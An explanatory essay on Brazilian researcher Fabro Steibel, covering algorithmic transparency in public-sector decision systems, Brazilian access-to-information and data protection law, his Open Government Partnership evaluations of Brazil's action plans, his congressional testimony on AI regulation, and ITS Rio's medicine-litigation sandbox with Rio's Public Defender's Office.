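# Fabro Steibel on algorithmic transparency and AI in the Brazilian public sector

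## Who is Fabro Steibel, and what does it mean for a public algorithm to be transparent?

Fabro Steibel is a Brazilian researcher who leads a research organisation, the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), as its executive director. He holds a doctorate from the University of Leeds and did postdoctoral work on online public consultations at the Universidade Federal Fluminense. For years he worked as an independent researcher assessing whether Brazil's government kept its promises about openness. That experience is his main connection to algorithmic transparency, which means giving people the information they need to evaluate an organisation's software and hold the organisation to account.

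Steibel has written mostly about human rights, open government and technology, and the definitions of algorithmic transparency below come from other people.

### His posts, past and present

Open government means governing so that the public can see what the state does, take part in it and hold it to account. Brazil is a founding member of the Open Government Partnership (OGP), an international body whose member governments publish action plans with commitments to openness. The OGP's Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) assesses whether governments carry out those commitments, and Steibel was its researcher for Brazil.

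His biographies differ on which of his roles are current, though all list him as head of ITS Rio. The Open Government Partnership (OGP) profile *Fabro Steibel*, which is undated, lists him as an independent researcher, an open government fellow of the Organization of American States (OAS) and a professor at the business school ESPM in Rio. The World Economic Forum's *Fabro Steibel*, also undated, gives the OGP and OAS roles in the present tense and adds an affiliation with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The e-Governance Conference's *Fabro Steibel* (2024) describes him as an alumnus of the Harvard center and mentions neither the OGP nor the OAS. The OGP research is probably best treated as past work, and the status of the OAS fellowship is unclear.

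The National Council for Personal Data Protection and Privacy (CNPD) advises Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD. Steibel sat on the first council as an alternate for a civil society seat, nominated by ITS Rio. The 2024 conference biography and BrCris' *Fabro Boaz Steibel*, an entry in a Brazilian research database, both describe him as a member. But President Lula appointed a second council in June 2024, and Steibel is missing from the full list of members and alternates in CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2024-2025* (2025). He is also not among the members listed as present or excused in CNPD's *Ata da 1ª Reunião Extraordinária do Conselho Consultivo* (2025), the minutes of a September 2025 meeting. So he is a former member, unless he has returned very recently. Later CNPD minutes anticipated new civil society members in 2026.

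### What the terms mean

Open data are government data in machine-readable form that anyone may reuse, such as a file of every benefit payment in a city. That file could show where the money went without showing how the city chose the recipients.

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or helps officials make them. Some use machine learning to derive their behaviour from past examples, while others apply a few rules written by a programmer. This discussion includes both because either kind can reject a person's application.

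Algorithmic transparency has no universally accepted definition, according to Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024) in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, a review for the Global Partnership on AI. A short brief from the same project, with the same title, defines it as giving people inside or outside the organisation access to information about an algorithm for evaluation and accountability. An agency could publish a lot of information that doesn't help anyone evaluate the algorithm, so Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena also discuss a stricter standard of "meaningful" transparency, under which outsiders must be able to use the information to judge how the tool or the agency performs.

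Explainability is narrower than transparency and concerns whether a person can understand how or why a system reached a result. An agency can run an explainable system without explaining it to anyone, or publish many documents about a system whose individual results its own staff cannot explain.

Governments disclose information in two ways. In active transparency, they publish it without being asked, for instance in a public register of algorithms. In passive transparency, they release it when somebody requests it. Passive transparency has a weakness with software because people rarely ask about a system they have never heard of.

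### One refused application

"Transparency" can mean disclosing at least four different things: that a system exists, how it works, why it decided a particular case as it did, and how well it performs overall. An invented case shows how these differ.

Suppose a food allowance is open to households with a monthly income of up to R$300 per person. Ana applies for herself, her two children and her brother. They live on R$1,000 a month, or R$250 each, so they qualify. The software checks her application against an employment register. In March her brother lost a job that paid R$1,400 a month, but his employer never reported it, so the register still lists him as employed. The software adds his old wage to the household's income, which brings the total to R$2,400, or R$600 per person. It rejects the application, and Ana receives a message that her household does not meet the criteria.

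If the agency discloses only that the system exists, Ana learns that software handled her application. She needs to know at least this much, because she cannot invoke a right against automated decisions without knowing that one was made.

If the agency explains how the system works, Ana learns the R$300 limit, the formula and the names of the databases. A lawyer could then check whether the formula matches the law. But when Ana does the sum herself, she gets R$250 and is even more confused.

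She needs to be told that she was refused because the software counted R$1,400 in wages for her brother. Then she knows what went wrong and which document to look for.

Overall performance is a separate matter, and the choice of figure can mislead. Suppose the software processes 100,000 applications and gets 97% of them right, but all 3,000 mistakes fall among the 10,000 people it refused. Then three in ten refusals were wrong, which the 97% figure doesn't show. Ana doesn't need the error rate among refusals to fix her own case, but a journalist, an auditor or a judge would need it to find out whether her case was a fluke.

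French law already treats some of these disclosures separately, so an agency could comply with one requirement and breach another. According to Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, the 2016 Digital Republic law requires explicit notice to the person whenever an individual decision is based on algorithmic processing. A separate article requires certain public bodies to publish the rules that define their main algorithms.

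### Why source code may not help

Publishing the source code, the instructions that programmers write, would be close to useless for Ana, even though it looks like the most complete disclosure available. The code correctly adds up the household's wages and compares the total with a limit. The mistake is in the employment register, so reading the program would not reveal it.

The published code may also differ from the version that was running on the day of the refusal, and the limit may be stored in a separate settings file. Code reveals even less about a machine learning system, because it mostly describes how to combine inputs with a large set of learned numbers, and the system's behaviour depends on those numbers. Someone who has the code but not the trained model cannot reproduce the system's decisions.

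Publishing the code can still help. A programmer could find a formula that counts children incorrectly, which might help thousands of applicants at once. But Ana benefits only if experts have time to examine the code. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena list source code, the model and the data as separate things an agency might open up, along with giving independent experts access to audit the system. They also report a classification by the Ada Lovelace Institute and others in which disclosing code and explaining an algorithm's logic are distinct mechanisms, so an agency that publishes its code has not necessarily explained how the algorithm works.

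### Reasons for secrecy

Agencies have some good reasons, and some weaker ones, to withhold some of this information. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena name data protection, intellectual property, cybersecurity and the confidentiality of defence work as legitimate limits on algorithmic transparency. Fraud control is another common argument. If a tax office publishes the exact pattern that triggers an inspection, dishonest taxpayers can avoid that pattern.

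The fraud argument against disclosure is strong for detection rules but weak for eligibility rules such as the R$300 limit, which people are supposed to know. It is also a weak reason to hide that a fraud detection system exists or how often it flags innocent people.

Explaining a decision can expose personal data, even in a case like Ana's. She was refused because of her brother's wages. She presumably knows where he worked, but in another family the same explanation could reveal an income that a relative had kept private. Publishing the training data of a welfare model would expose far more people. Publishing error rates avoids both problems, as long as the groups are large enough to hide individuals.

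Security can justify withholding server details, passwords and known vulnerabilities, but seldom a description of what the software does. Trade secrets usually belong to a supplier. A company that sold the agency a scoring model, for example, may not want competitors to see it. This is a problem in government because the agency chose the supplier and signed the contract, and the citizen had no say in either. If the agency wrote its own software for handing out food allowances, it is unlikely to have competitors to protect it from.

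### What Brazilian law gives a citizen

Two laws provide most of the legal basis for transparency in Brazil's public algorithms. The Access to Information Law, Law 12.527 of 2011, covers information held by the state. As enacted, it lets any person request information from public bodies without giving a reason, and requires those bodies to publish some information without being asked. A reporter who has never applied for a benefit can use it to request a contract, a manual or an error report.

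The 2011 law was not written with algorithms in mind and creates no specific duty to list them or explain their results. Requests cover only information that already exists, so if the agency never measured an algorithm's error rate, there may be no report to release. The law also protects classified information, private personal information and other secrets recognised in legislation, so agencies can use the arguments for secrecy described above to refuse requests.

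Article 20 of the general data protection law, or LGPD (*Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018*, 2018, in the Câmara dos Deputados' updated text), gives people the right to request review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of personal data. Its first paragraph requires the organisation to give, on request, clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to commercial and industrial secrets. Silva and Cruz read these provisions as a right to review and a right to explanation. A law of February 2026 changed other parts of the LGPD, but the wording of Article 20 dates from 2018 and 2019.

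Article 20 covers only decisions made "solely" by automated processing. If an official clicks "confirm" on every refusal the software proposes, the agency can argue that a human made the decision and that the article does not apply. Agencies could make the same argument about many of the systems that help officials decide.

The original 2018 law required review by a natural person. A provisional measure removed those words that December, and a presidential veto in 2019 stopped Congress from restoring the requirement. Silva and Silva, in *A visão dos tribunais sobre a revisão das decisões automatizadas*, note that the law now does not expressly state who should carry out the review. An agency could arguably run Ana's application through the same software again, which would consult the same register, get R$600 and refuse her a second time.

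Sardinha writes that unfair and discriminatory decisions may persist without a human reviewer, but that requiring one may discourage digital businesses. The second concern is much weaker when the reviewer would be a civil servant and the decision concerns a public benefit. European law instead gives people a general right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions and, where exceptions allow such decisions, requires safeguards that include human intervention. Juliano Maranhão and a co-author argue that the Brazilian rules differ from the European ones because of how Brazil's legislators worded the right to review, so European guarantees do not necessarily apply in Brazil.

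Even the right to information may not give Ana what she needs. "Criteria and procedures" could mean the reason for her refusal, but an agency could also answer with just the R$300 limit and the name of the register, which wouldn't help her. Articles 18 and 19 of the LGPD also let people request access to their own data, learn where it came from and demand correction. But the faulty record is her brother's, so he would probably have to make that request.

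Article 23 also requires public bodies to say when they process personal data and to give the legal basis, purpose, procedures and practices, preferably on their websites. State-owned companies fall under the same chapter when they carry out public policy. These disclosures could reveal a hidden system, although the article does not require agencies to say which decisions they have automated.

Overall performance gets the least attention. If an organisation withholds its criteria on grounds of trade secrecy, the data protection agency may audit the processing, but it is not required to, and the audit covers only discrimination. An outdated employment register that hurts applicants of every kind could fall outside such an audit. The agency can also ask public bodies to publish data protection impact reports, which describe risks and safeguards, but the LGPD does not generally require organisations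 to publish error rates. The law also excludes processing done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or criminal investigation, so Article 20 gives no right of review over a police system used only for those purposes. Brazil's AI bill and the federal AI rules of 2026 are relevant to some of these gaps.

The two laws can also conflict, because one favours disclosure and the other restricts the use of personal data. The CNPD set up a working group on reconciling them in 2024. Public bodies are still writing their own instructions. For example, CFBio, the federal council that regulates biologists, issued its *Guia para Harmonização entre a Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* in 2026. An official who receives a request about an algorithm may therefore have to decide whether the answer would expose someone's personal data before deciding how much of the system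 to explain.

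## What did Steibel's open government research measure, and what did it find?

Steibel's reports for the IRM measured whether Brazil's government kept its promises about openness, and whether keeping them changed how the government worked. Brazil's third action plan, which ran from December 2016 to June 2018, contained 16 commitments, none of which dealt with algorithms. The government finished all or most of the work on ten of them, but only three brought more than a marginal change in openness.

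### How an IRM report works

An OGP action plan covers two years, and each commitment has a responsible agency and milestones. The IRM's researcher is based in the country being assessed. Steibel assessed Brazil's third plan once for its first year and again after it ended.

Steibel drew on the government's own progress reports, published documents, monitoring meetings, a survey and interviews, and he checked some claims himself. For one commitment, officials told him they had put best practices for public participation into a new standard for government websites. In *Brazil End-of-Term Report 2016–2018*, Steibel (2020) wrote that he looked through the portal, found nothing about participation and counted the milestone as not achieved.

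Steibel had little testimony to work from. He invited 193 people from 111 institutions to take part, and for the first assessment he got 21 survey answers and 11 interviews. The interview list includes only eight different people, with Neide de Sordi of Open Knowledge Brazil listed three times. For the final assessment he received 18 responses, none of which addressed three of the commitments. Most of the people he asked had also worked on the plan, so their answers are weak evidence of how outsiders saw it.

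The researcher then rates each commitment. The definitions below come from Steibel's first assessment, published as the Open Government Partnership's *Brazil Mid Term Report 2016 2018* (2018), and his final one.

| Rating | What the researcher judges | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Whether the text promises activities that someone could verify and measure | None, low, medium, high |
| Relevance | Whether the commitment serves access to information, civic participation or public accountability | Judged for each value |
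| Potential impact | How far the commitment would solve the problem if the government did all of it | None, minor, moderate, transformative |
| Completion | How much of the work the government has done | Not started, limited, substantial, complete |
| "Did it open government?" | How far government practice changed | Worsened, did not change, marginal, major, outstanding |

A researcher can judge a commitment's specificity, relevance and potential impact from its text, before the government has done anything. Technology is a fourth value under relevance, but it counts only when it serves one of the other three. The IRM gives a commitment a star, marking it as exemplary, if it is relevant, at least moderately specific, potentially transformative and substantially completed.

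The question "Did it open government?" appears only in the final report. A change is graded "major" if it is a step forward but remains limited in scope or scale, and "outstanding" if it has transformed business as usual in its area. The researcher assesses government practice just after the plan ends, which is too early to measure effects on the public, so neither grade means that people's lives improved.

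Researchers rate the text that the government formally submitted to the OGP. Agencies often want to change their milestones halfway through, but the old milestones still count unless the changes are submitted. This makes it harder to replace a missed target with an easier one.

Before publication, IRM staff check the draft and a panel of international experts reviews the evidence. The government and selected civil society organisations then comment, followed by the public. The public had two weeks, until 14 May 2018, to comment on Steibel's first assessment, according to the Open Government Partnership's web page inviting comments, *Brazil Mid-Term Report 2016-2018* (2018). Some comments clearly had an effect; for example, Steibel included an objection from the free-expression group Article 19 that the federal comptroller (CGU), which coordinates Brazil's OGP process, no longer answered directly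 to the presidency and now had the same rank as the ministries it audits.

### Brazil's third action plan

Civil society organisations had lost confidence in the second plan and abandoned the process. For the third, the government and civil society chose themes together, partly through a public poll that drew 678 votes, and then held 27 workshops to write the commitments. In *Brazil Progress Report 2016–17*, a draft of his first assessment, Steibel (2018) counted 105 people at the workshops. Of these, 57 came from civil society, a category that included universities and companies. Only the electoral court's commitment had no civil society input.

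This took place while Congress was impeaching President Dilma Rousseff and a corruption investigation, Operation Car Wash, was sending politicians and executives to jail. Yet none of the commitments directly addressed party financing or corruption between politicians and companies. Steibel noted that neither side had made these topics a priority during the consultation.

His main criticism was that the commitments lacked ambition. He rated the potential impact of ten as minor, four as moderate and two as transformative. All 16 counted as relevant, so the relevance rating did not distinguish strong commitments from weak ones.

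The government fully or substantially completed 62.5% of the commitments in Brazil's third plan, according to a footnote in the Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* on the 2021–2023 plan. This matches Steibel's final report, which lists three of the 16 commitments as complete and seven as substantially complete. But the figure looks less impressive next to his ratings for change in practice. The table counts each commitment once, under its best rating.

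| Completion | Commitments | Major or outstanding change | Marginal change | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Substantial | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Limited | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

62.5% of the commitments were mostly or fully completed, but fewer than one in five changed government practice in a major way. Similarly, the fifth plan had a completion rate of 66.7%, but the IRM found no significant early results from any of its 12 commitments. Completion is also a poor measure of how well the government worked with civil society. The government fully completed 34 of the 52 commitments in the second plan, which civil society abandoned, but only three of the 16 in the third.

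Some of the completion ratings look generous too. The government dropped three of the seven milestones in a commitment on open government in states and cities without telling the OGP, and Steibel still rated it substantially complete. He rated a portal for evaluating public services complete, although he found no public evidence beyond officials' statements for three milestones. He tested five of the 1,751 services listed there, and they worked as described. The portal had collected only 864 opinions from users.

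The plan's one starred commitment concerned open educational materials, which anyone may use and adapt. The education ministry launched a platform with 28,000 items, and the government began spending on open materials instead of copyrighted ones. Steibel rated the change in access to information as outstanding. He gave the same rating for participation in the federal government's four-year budget plan, though de Sordi told him that only a few specialised organisations took part.

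A commitment on freedom of information requests led to a major change. The government set a maximum deadline for answers and measured whether agencies met it. But a database of prison inspections, which Steibel had considered potentially transformative, was never built. The government offered R$600,000 for a civil society partner but failed three times to find one.

After the first year, Steibel made five recommendations:

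- redesign the consultation so that it produces more ambitious commitments
- address major public issues such as party financing and corruption
- involve companies in carrying out commitments
- bring in other parts of the state, such as prosecutors and legislatures
- prepare a transition plan for the 2018 elections

In the final report he added that commitments should aim at results and contain measurable activities.

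### The open data commitment, from promise to rating

The government did most of what it promised in the plan's first commitment but achieved little. Federal agencies were publishing more and more open data, but journalists, companies and civil society organisations made little use of it. The planning ministry promised to match the data it supplied to what people wanted. The commitment's nine milestones began with identifying who could help and ended with two pilot projects.

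Steibel rated the commitment's specificity as medium because the text named the two pilots but left the scope of many deliverables unclear. The commitment was relevant to access to information, civic participation and technology. He rated its potential impact as minor, reasoning that pilots are more likely to inspire later projects than to open government within two years. Augusto Herrmann Batista, the ministry's representative, agreed but thought the long-term potential was higher.

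After the first year, completion was limited. The ministry had carried out five milestones, though not as intended, and had not started the other four. Its team had changed and shrunk. The ministry had agreed on new milestones with civil society but had not submitted them to the OGP, so Steibel kept rating the old ones.

By the end, the ministry had completed eight of the nine. An online consultation drew 593 contributions on which data to prioritise, and a small group of officials and civil society representatives then planned projects in health and education. The health pilot was a public data challenge in Brasília with more than 500 participants, and the winning team mapped human papillomavirus vaccination coverage. The other pilot, on monitoring the construction of public nurseries, was unfinished. Steibel raised the completion rating to substantial.

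Steibel rated the change in openness as marginal. Herrmann Batista told him that the health pilot gave people new access to useful data. Carmela Zigoni of INESC, a research and advocacy organisation, said that neither the pilot nor the joint workshops had changed the status quo, and that the pilot did not clearly match supply to demand. Steibel concluded that both sides saw a positive but marginal contribution, which seems kinder to the ministry than Zigoni's comments. He gave no figures for data use before or after, even though low use was the problem the commitment was meant to solve. His evidence for low use was what participants had said in workshops.

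The next plan did not continue this commitment but included another on the use of open data, which Steibel's *Brazil Design Report 2018−2020* (2020) lists as "Open Data Ecosystem". In the fifth plan, the government promised a council of open data users, which it designed but did not set up. The supply of open data has kept growing. The federal portal now holds more than 15,000 datasets, according to the state news agency, Agência Brasil (2026), though that number doesn't show whether anyone uses them.

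### Online participation and Mudamos

Steibel has also studied how governments use the internet to involve citizens. He wrote about the online consultation on Brazil's internet bill (2012), compared Mexican and Brazilian government websites (2013), and wrote about Mudamos (2019), an ITS Rio app for signing bills proposed by citizens.

In a 2016 interview with Adilson Vaz Cabral Filho for the journal EPTIC, Steibel explained why the institute built Mudamos. Brazil's 1988 constitution lets citizens propose bills if they gather enough signatures, but only four such bills had become law. He thought the main obstacle was collecting signatures, because it is hard to see who is signing and what they are signing. Petition websites collect signatures quickly, but the government doesn't accept them as valid. Notaries and the electoral court can verify people's identities, but using them for every petition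 would cost too much. Mudamos lets people sign by phone and records the signatures on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, so that anyone can check them. This might get more bills to Congress, which would still have to pass them.

Steibel also thought that participation needs more than good software. In a consultation, the government asks for opinions and then decides whatever it likes. He preferred collaboration, in which the state remains responsible but shares the decision. He wanted governments to tell people what came of their suggestions, because otherwise they take part once and never return. He warned against mistaking a small, active public for the whole country. Only 54% of Brazilians had internet access at the time, and he saw little point in recruiting 10,000 participants in Rio if all of them were white men from the city's wealthy South Zone. He still thought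 that opening online channels and working to bring more people in was better than keeping the channels closed.

Cabral Filho asked whether the real obstacle was unwilling governments rather than a lack of tools. Steibel disagreed that the state was indifferent and pointed to the growth in transparency portals and public consultations over the previous 20 years, though the OGP's critics take a harsher view.

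### Was the OGP a smokescreen?

Fraundorfer (2017), in *The Open Government Partnership*, argued that three founding members, Brazil, the United States and the United Kingdom, used the OGP to distract from corruption and secrecy. Part of the evidence comes from IRM reports, including Steibel's report on Brazil's second plan.

In Brazil, most of the 32 commitments in the first plan were in preparation before the OGP existed. The government wrote the plan largely alone, consulted organisations it already knew and then sidelined the civil society working group. The second consultation began well, but civil society had no part in the final decisions and many organisations left.

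The American government also filled its first plan mostly with work already under way, and only two of the 26 commitments in its second were potentially transformative. Meanwhile, the public learned about its surveillance programmes, and in 2015 a White House office exempted itself from freedom of information rules. In Britain, existing government work heavily influenced the first plan's 41 commitments. The second plan was more collaborative, but a staff shortage stopped all contact with civil society for two months, and only four of its 21 commitments were potentially transformative. The government later tried to restrict its Freedom of Information Act.

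This is good evidence that the three governments promised little and kept control of the process, but weaker evidence that they meant to distract anyone. A government can spy on journalists and run a feeble openness programme without using the programme to hide the spying. Fraundorfer also credited civil society pressure with improving the British process, which would be odd if the whole exercise were for show.

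The article appeared before Steibel assessed the third plan, and it described Brazil's OGP process as disintegrating. The process later recovered. Civil society helped write and carry out the third plan, and Steibel found that the government had followed all five recommendations from the previous IRM report, though two of them only indirectly. One of those two was to include national priorities. Steibel credited the government with doing so, but in the same report he urged it to take up party financing and corruption, so Fraundorfer's complaint about ambition still holds.

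Independent assessment can reveal that a government hasn't finished something it claims to have finished, and it gives critics evidence they can cite, but it can't force a government to promise anything difficult. It can also come too late. Steibel's final report on the third plan came out in October 2020, more than two years after the plan ended. His report on the design of the 2018–2020 plan came out the same month, when that plan was almost over.

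An assessor cannot give civil society a vote on the ministerial committee that runs Brazil's Open Government Partnership (OGP) process. Brazilian organisations asked for seats on the committee in 2014, but during the 2021–2023 plan their working group could still only advise it, according to the OGP. A newer anti-corruption council lets civil society members vote, but the council itself is only advisory.

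## What has Steibel said about AI, and what has his institute tried in public bodies?

Steibel has spoken to Brazil's Congress about AI at least four times since 2022, mostly about how to regulate it without discouraging innovation and how it will affect jobs. He discussed the government's own use of AI only briefly, and none of the four talks was about algorithmic transparency. His institute, ITS Rio, has more practical experience, having worked with Rio de Janeiro's public defenders on a prototype that used their records of lawsuits over medicines.

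### Two axioms for an AI law

In April 2022, Steibel spoke at the first public hearing of a commission of jurists that was helping the Senate redraft the AI bills the Chamber of Deputies had passed. His panel discussed what the law should regulate, and he offered two "axioms" on behalf of ITS Rio. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the verbatim record, contains his full testimony.

The first was that the law should list specific AI techniques instead of relying on one general definition. He took the idea from the European Commission's draft AI law, which listed techniques such as machine learning in an annex. He said experts had disagreed about what AI is for at least 30 years, whereas everyone agreed on what a computer network was when Brazil wrote its internet law. Legislators could leave low-risk and future technologies off the list until they saw a reason to add them. The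 bill he was criticising was PL 21/2020, according to his slides, *Dois axiomas para regulação de AI no Brasil* (2022). The bill's first version defined the system but left out the data model, which he compared to thinking of Fabro without everything he knows.

A list of techniques would work badly for decisions about benefits, because the simple program that refused Ana in the earlier example might not use any technique on the list. Loren Spíndola, who represented the software industry association ABES on the same panel, praised the bill for excluding simple automation, saying the law would otherwise cover Excel. Excluding most spreadsheets makes sense, but an agency can also use a spreadsheet to refuse someone food aid. The EU later dropped its own list of techniques, and the AI Act it adopted in 2024 has a general definition.

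Steibel's second axiom was that obligations should depend on risk, so that the law separates what the state should ban from what it should encourage. He described four levels in the European draft:

- banned practices, where he placed facial recognition for public security
- high-risk systems, such as smart toys, which need certification that the authorities can revoke
- a vaguer group that uses personal data in certain circumstances
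- small providers, which get help such as public databases and cheaper documentation

This is more useful for algorithmic transparency because it bases duties on how a system affects people. Under the European draft, AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits was high-risk. The draft's third level consisted mainly of transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Steibel presented that level as a matter of personal data and didn't mention these disclosures.

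He warned against copying the European scale, saying that a use that is risky in Europe may not be risky in Brazil, and vice versa. His example was facial recognition in policing, which he said raises different questions in a country where racism is more structural. One of his slides linked to an article in the magazine *piauí* about algorithms and racism. Facial recognition in policing was the closest he came in the four talks to discussing a particular government use of AI, and he did not say which risk level Brazil should assign it.

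Other panel members said more about transparency. Ig Bittencourt, a professor at the Federal University of Alagoas, wanted it to cover how developers built a system, how they designed it to change, why it made a decision and what effects it has on people. The design for change matters because if a system keeps learning from new data, an explanation published in January could be wrong by June. Tanara Lauschner of the Federal University of Amazonas pointed out that researchers often explain an opaque model by building a second model, which may be just as opaque. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, suggested a central repository of AI experience for all government bodies. It would help officials avoid each other's mistakes, though citizens would benefit directly only if they could read it too.

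The organisers had asked Steibel's panel about definitions and had scheduled transparency and explainability for hearings in May, so it would be unfair to read much into his silence here.

### Protection and innovation together

Steibel's next two talks were about work. On 5 October 2023 he spoke at the Chamber of Deputies' centre for strategic studies. In his slides, *O inesperado-esperado* (2023), he urged legislators to say "and" instead of "or", arguing that Brazil needs both social protection and support for innovation.

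On one slide, Steibel called data AI's great defect and cited a study of real mortgage data, which found that the tools lenders use to approve or reject loans were less accurate for minorities. The same problem could arise with public benefits, and an agency would have to publish error rates for each group to reveal it. Both points are inferences from his example, since the slides are about loans and jobs and propose no disclosure rules.

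On another slide, he called the risk to national sovereignty the greatest threat to future employment. The slide doesn't define sovereignty. Dependence on foreign AI companies is a natural reading, but he could also have meant control over data or computing infrastructure. He also expected internships to change a lot, which would affect people's first jobs, and new professions such as "prompt engineer" to emerge.

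The deck describes AI as finding patterns across very many cases, and calls it "incredibly stupid" because information is different from knowledge. A well-informed sceptic could say this in 2023, but AI has become far more capable since then, so the slide is a poor guide to what a government system can do now. The point about data holds up better, because a much more capable model would still refuse Ana if it relied on the outdated employment register.

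On 26 March 2024 Steibel spoke to the Senate. In *O caminho do meio* (2024), he argued that Brazil would gain jobs by combining AI regulation with the national AI strategy and other laws. He argued that regulation alone would not be enough because Brazil was behind in the digital market, with slow growth in technology jobs and little support for small companies.

Most of Steibel's examples came from health care, including a Brazilian startup that uses AI to reduce the overuse of antibiotics and a company that makes blood tests easier to get. He concluded that innovation in AI is not the same as Big Tech, and that to innovate is to increase access to rights. It's an attractive definition, and it gives a public body something to measure. A hospital could count how many more patients got a blood test, though it would also need to count wrongful refusals.

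He also listed risks in the legislation, including imposing the same obligations on large and small organisations and leaving open which uses count as risky. The deck ends by describing digital public infrastructure and interoperability as a unique opportunity. Digital public infrastructure usually means shared systems for things like identity and payments, and interoperability means different systems can exchange data. Both could help an agency check an application against several registers, but they could also spread a wrong record to every agency that consults it. That makes it more important to tell applicants where the data came from.

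### Who should supervise AI?

Steibel returned to the Chamber on 6 August 2025 for a hearing on the AI bill. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) classified the speakers at each session in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. At this hearing, 57.1% came from government, 28.6% from the private sector, 14.3% from civil society and none from academia.

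The subject was the proposed national system for AI governance, or SIA. According to the news outlet Brasil de Fato, existing regulators would keep the main role in their own sectors, and the SIA would cover economic activities that have no regulator. The government later proposed a separate bill to establish it, and in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, Marques Junior (2025) asked the AI commission of the lawyers' institute IAB for a legal opinion on that bill.

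In *O dilema dos Guarda-chuvas* ("The umbrella dilemma", 2025), Steibel named three problems: fragmentation between sectors, the powers of the residual authority, and market concentration. His proposed amendments included letting sector regulators prevail in their own fields and limiting the residual authority to acting "within its remit". He also wanted the law to exempt low-risk AI, AI whose risks are limited and already regulated, and AI that has just left a university or just started in a startup.

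The first amendment would settle which regulator prevails when two disagree, but it wouldn't make the rules more consistent across sectors. The exemptions for new systems are harder to defend in government. A benefits agency can refuse people with a university prototype as easily as with a commercial product, and there has been less time to find a new system's mistakes. Steibel was probably thinking of companies, since the slides mention them often and contain nothing on government use of AI. If Congress took up the idea, it could keep the exemption for research and small firms but deny it to any system that a public body uses to make decisions about people.

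Speakers at the hearings disagreed about whether public bodies need their own rules, and Rodrigues and colleagues list this among the choices still open. Some speakers favoured proportionate rules for the public sector, while others favoured uniform ones.

### Open-source generative AI

Steibel also co-authored two 2024 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The bibliography site csauthors.net lists them as *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* and *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI*. Both papers argue that the benefits of releasing such models openly outweigh the risks.

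The main objection is that a developer can't undo an open release. A company can shut down an online service that people are abusing, but it can't recall downloaded copies of a model, and someone with a copy can train it to ignore its safeguards.

A public agency can run an open model on its own computers, and outside researchers can test the same model instead of relying on a supplier's description. But access to the model reveals only part of the system. If an agency used an open model to sort benefit applications, applicants would also need to know what instructions officials gave it, which records it used and what happened to the applications it ranked last.

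### The sandbox at the Public Defender's Office

ITS Rio's most concrete work on AI in a public body began in July 2022, in partnership with the Rio de Janeiro Public Defender's Office, the German consulate in the city and several civil society organisations. ITS Rio's *AI Development Model for the Brazilian Justice Ecosystem* describes the project but names no author, so it is not evidence of Steibel's own views. Other people also speak for the institute. Its listed speaker at a hearing on the AI bill in August 2026 was its co-founder Sérgio Branco, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 12ª Reunião da CCS* (2026).

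Public defenders are lawyers paid by the state to represent people who can't afford one. In Brazil, many of their clients sue because the public health system has denied them a medicine or treatment. ITS Rio reports that there is one public defender for every 150,000 people, that the number of such cases grows by about 5% a year and that at least 500,000 are pending. It also reports more than 100 new cases over medicines a month in Rio, with occasional peaks of 10,000. Those two figures are so far apart that one may be a mistake.

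The partners called the project an "operational sandbox", meaning a controlled setting for developing the technology before anyone depends on it. They first set up a committee with experts from the defender's office, the public health institute Fiocruz and its national school of public health, the health policy institute IEPS, the NGO PretaLab and the technology sector. The committee chose the questions the tool should answer, set ethical and political parameters and listed requirements for using it safely.

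This gave people outside the office a say before anyone had written the software, when it is easiest to change. ITS Rio wanted the groups that the technology might affect to be represented, but its list of members includes no patients or former clients. Doctors and researchers can speak about patients' interests, but they may not know, for example, which details of a lawsuit a patient would want to hide from a neighbour. A lawsuit over a medicine can reveal a person's illness, yet ITS Rio describes the environment as secure without naming specific privacy measures.

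The committee mainly wanted to know whether the defendants in these cases were public or private. To find out, the team extracted 13,812 entries on plaintiffs, defendants and other parties from Verde, the office's case system. It also checked which of 7,000 listed medicines appeared in the defenders' cases.

The team then checked the database, in which each record has a unique identifier that other tables use to refer to it. They found no broken references and no party that appeared as both a person and an organisation. ITS Rio overstates what these checks do when it presents them as a way to ensure that the data accurately represent reality. They show that the tables are consistent with each other, but false entries can be consistent too, and the employment register in Ana's case could pass every check.

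Finally, the team wrote code for a prototype and published a dashboard of the main litigants and the regions where most cases arise. The team found 6,070 cases with at least one organisation as a defendant, of which 356 (5.86%) also had an individual defendant. It sorted the defendants in 5,097 cases by type, and over 97% were public bodies, more than half of them municipal. ITS Rio doesn't explain why the second count covers 973 fewer cases.

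The team expected this result because Brazil's public health system leaves most services to the municipalities. It could still be useful, because defenders who see that one city hall keeps refusing the same drug could negotiate with it once instead of suing it 200 times. But the published findings are counts, which ordinary database queries could produce. The harder technical problem was apparently extracting usable text from PDF files. ITS Rio concluded that even simple AI can help to analyse court data.

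The prototype also carried less risk than software that decides who gets a benefit. It gave lawyers information about defendants but did not choose which patients to help, so the project provides little evidence on how to explain or correct a refusal. A version that ranked patients by their chance of winning would have been a much harder test of the committee's safeguards.

ITS Rio says the project developed and transferred open-source technology, which would let other offices inspect and reuse the code. It offers the project as a possible model for the Brazilian public sector and refers readers to a toolkit for details. In its account, ITS Rio reports no accuracy test, no figures on how many defenders used the prototype, and nothing about whether it affected how many patients got their medicines. Steibel's open government reports rated whether a task was finished separately from whether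 it changed how government works, and for the sandbox there is evidence only that the task was finished.

### A proposed AI institute

ITS Rio has also proposed a new national body. *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, listed in ITS Rio's *Reports*, sets out the body's features and functions and covers potential challenges. The list doesn't credit the design to Steibel or anyone else.

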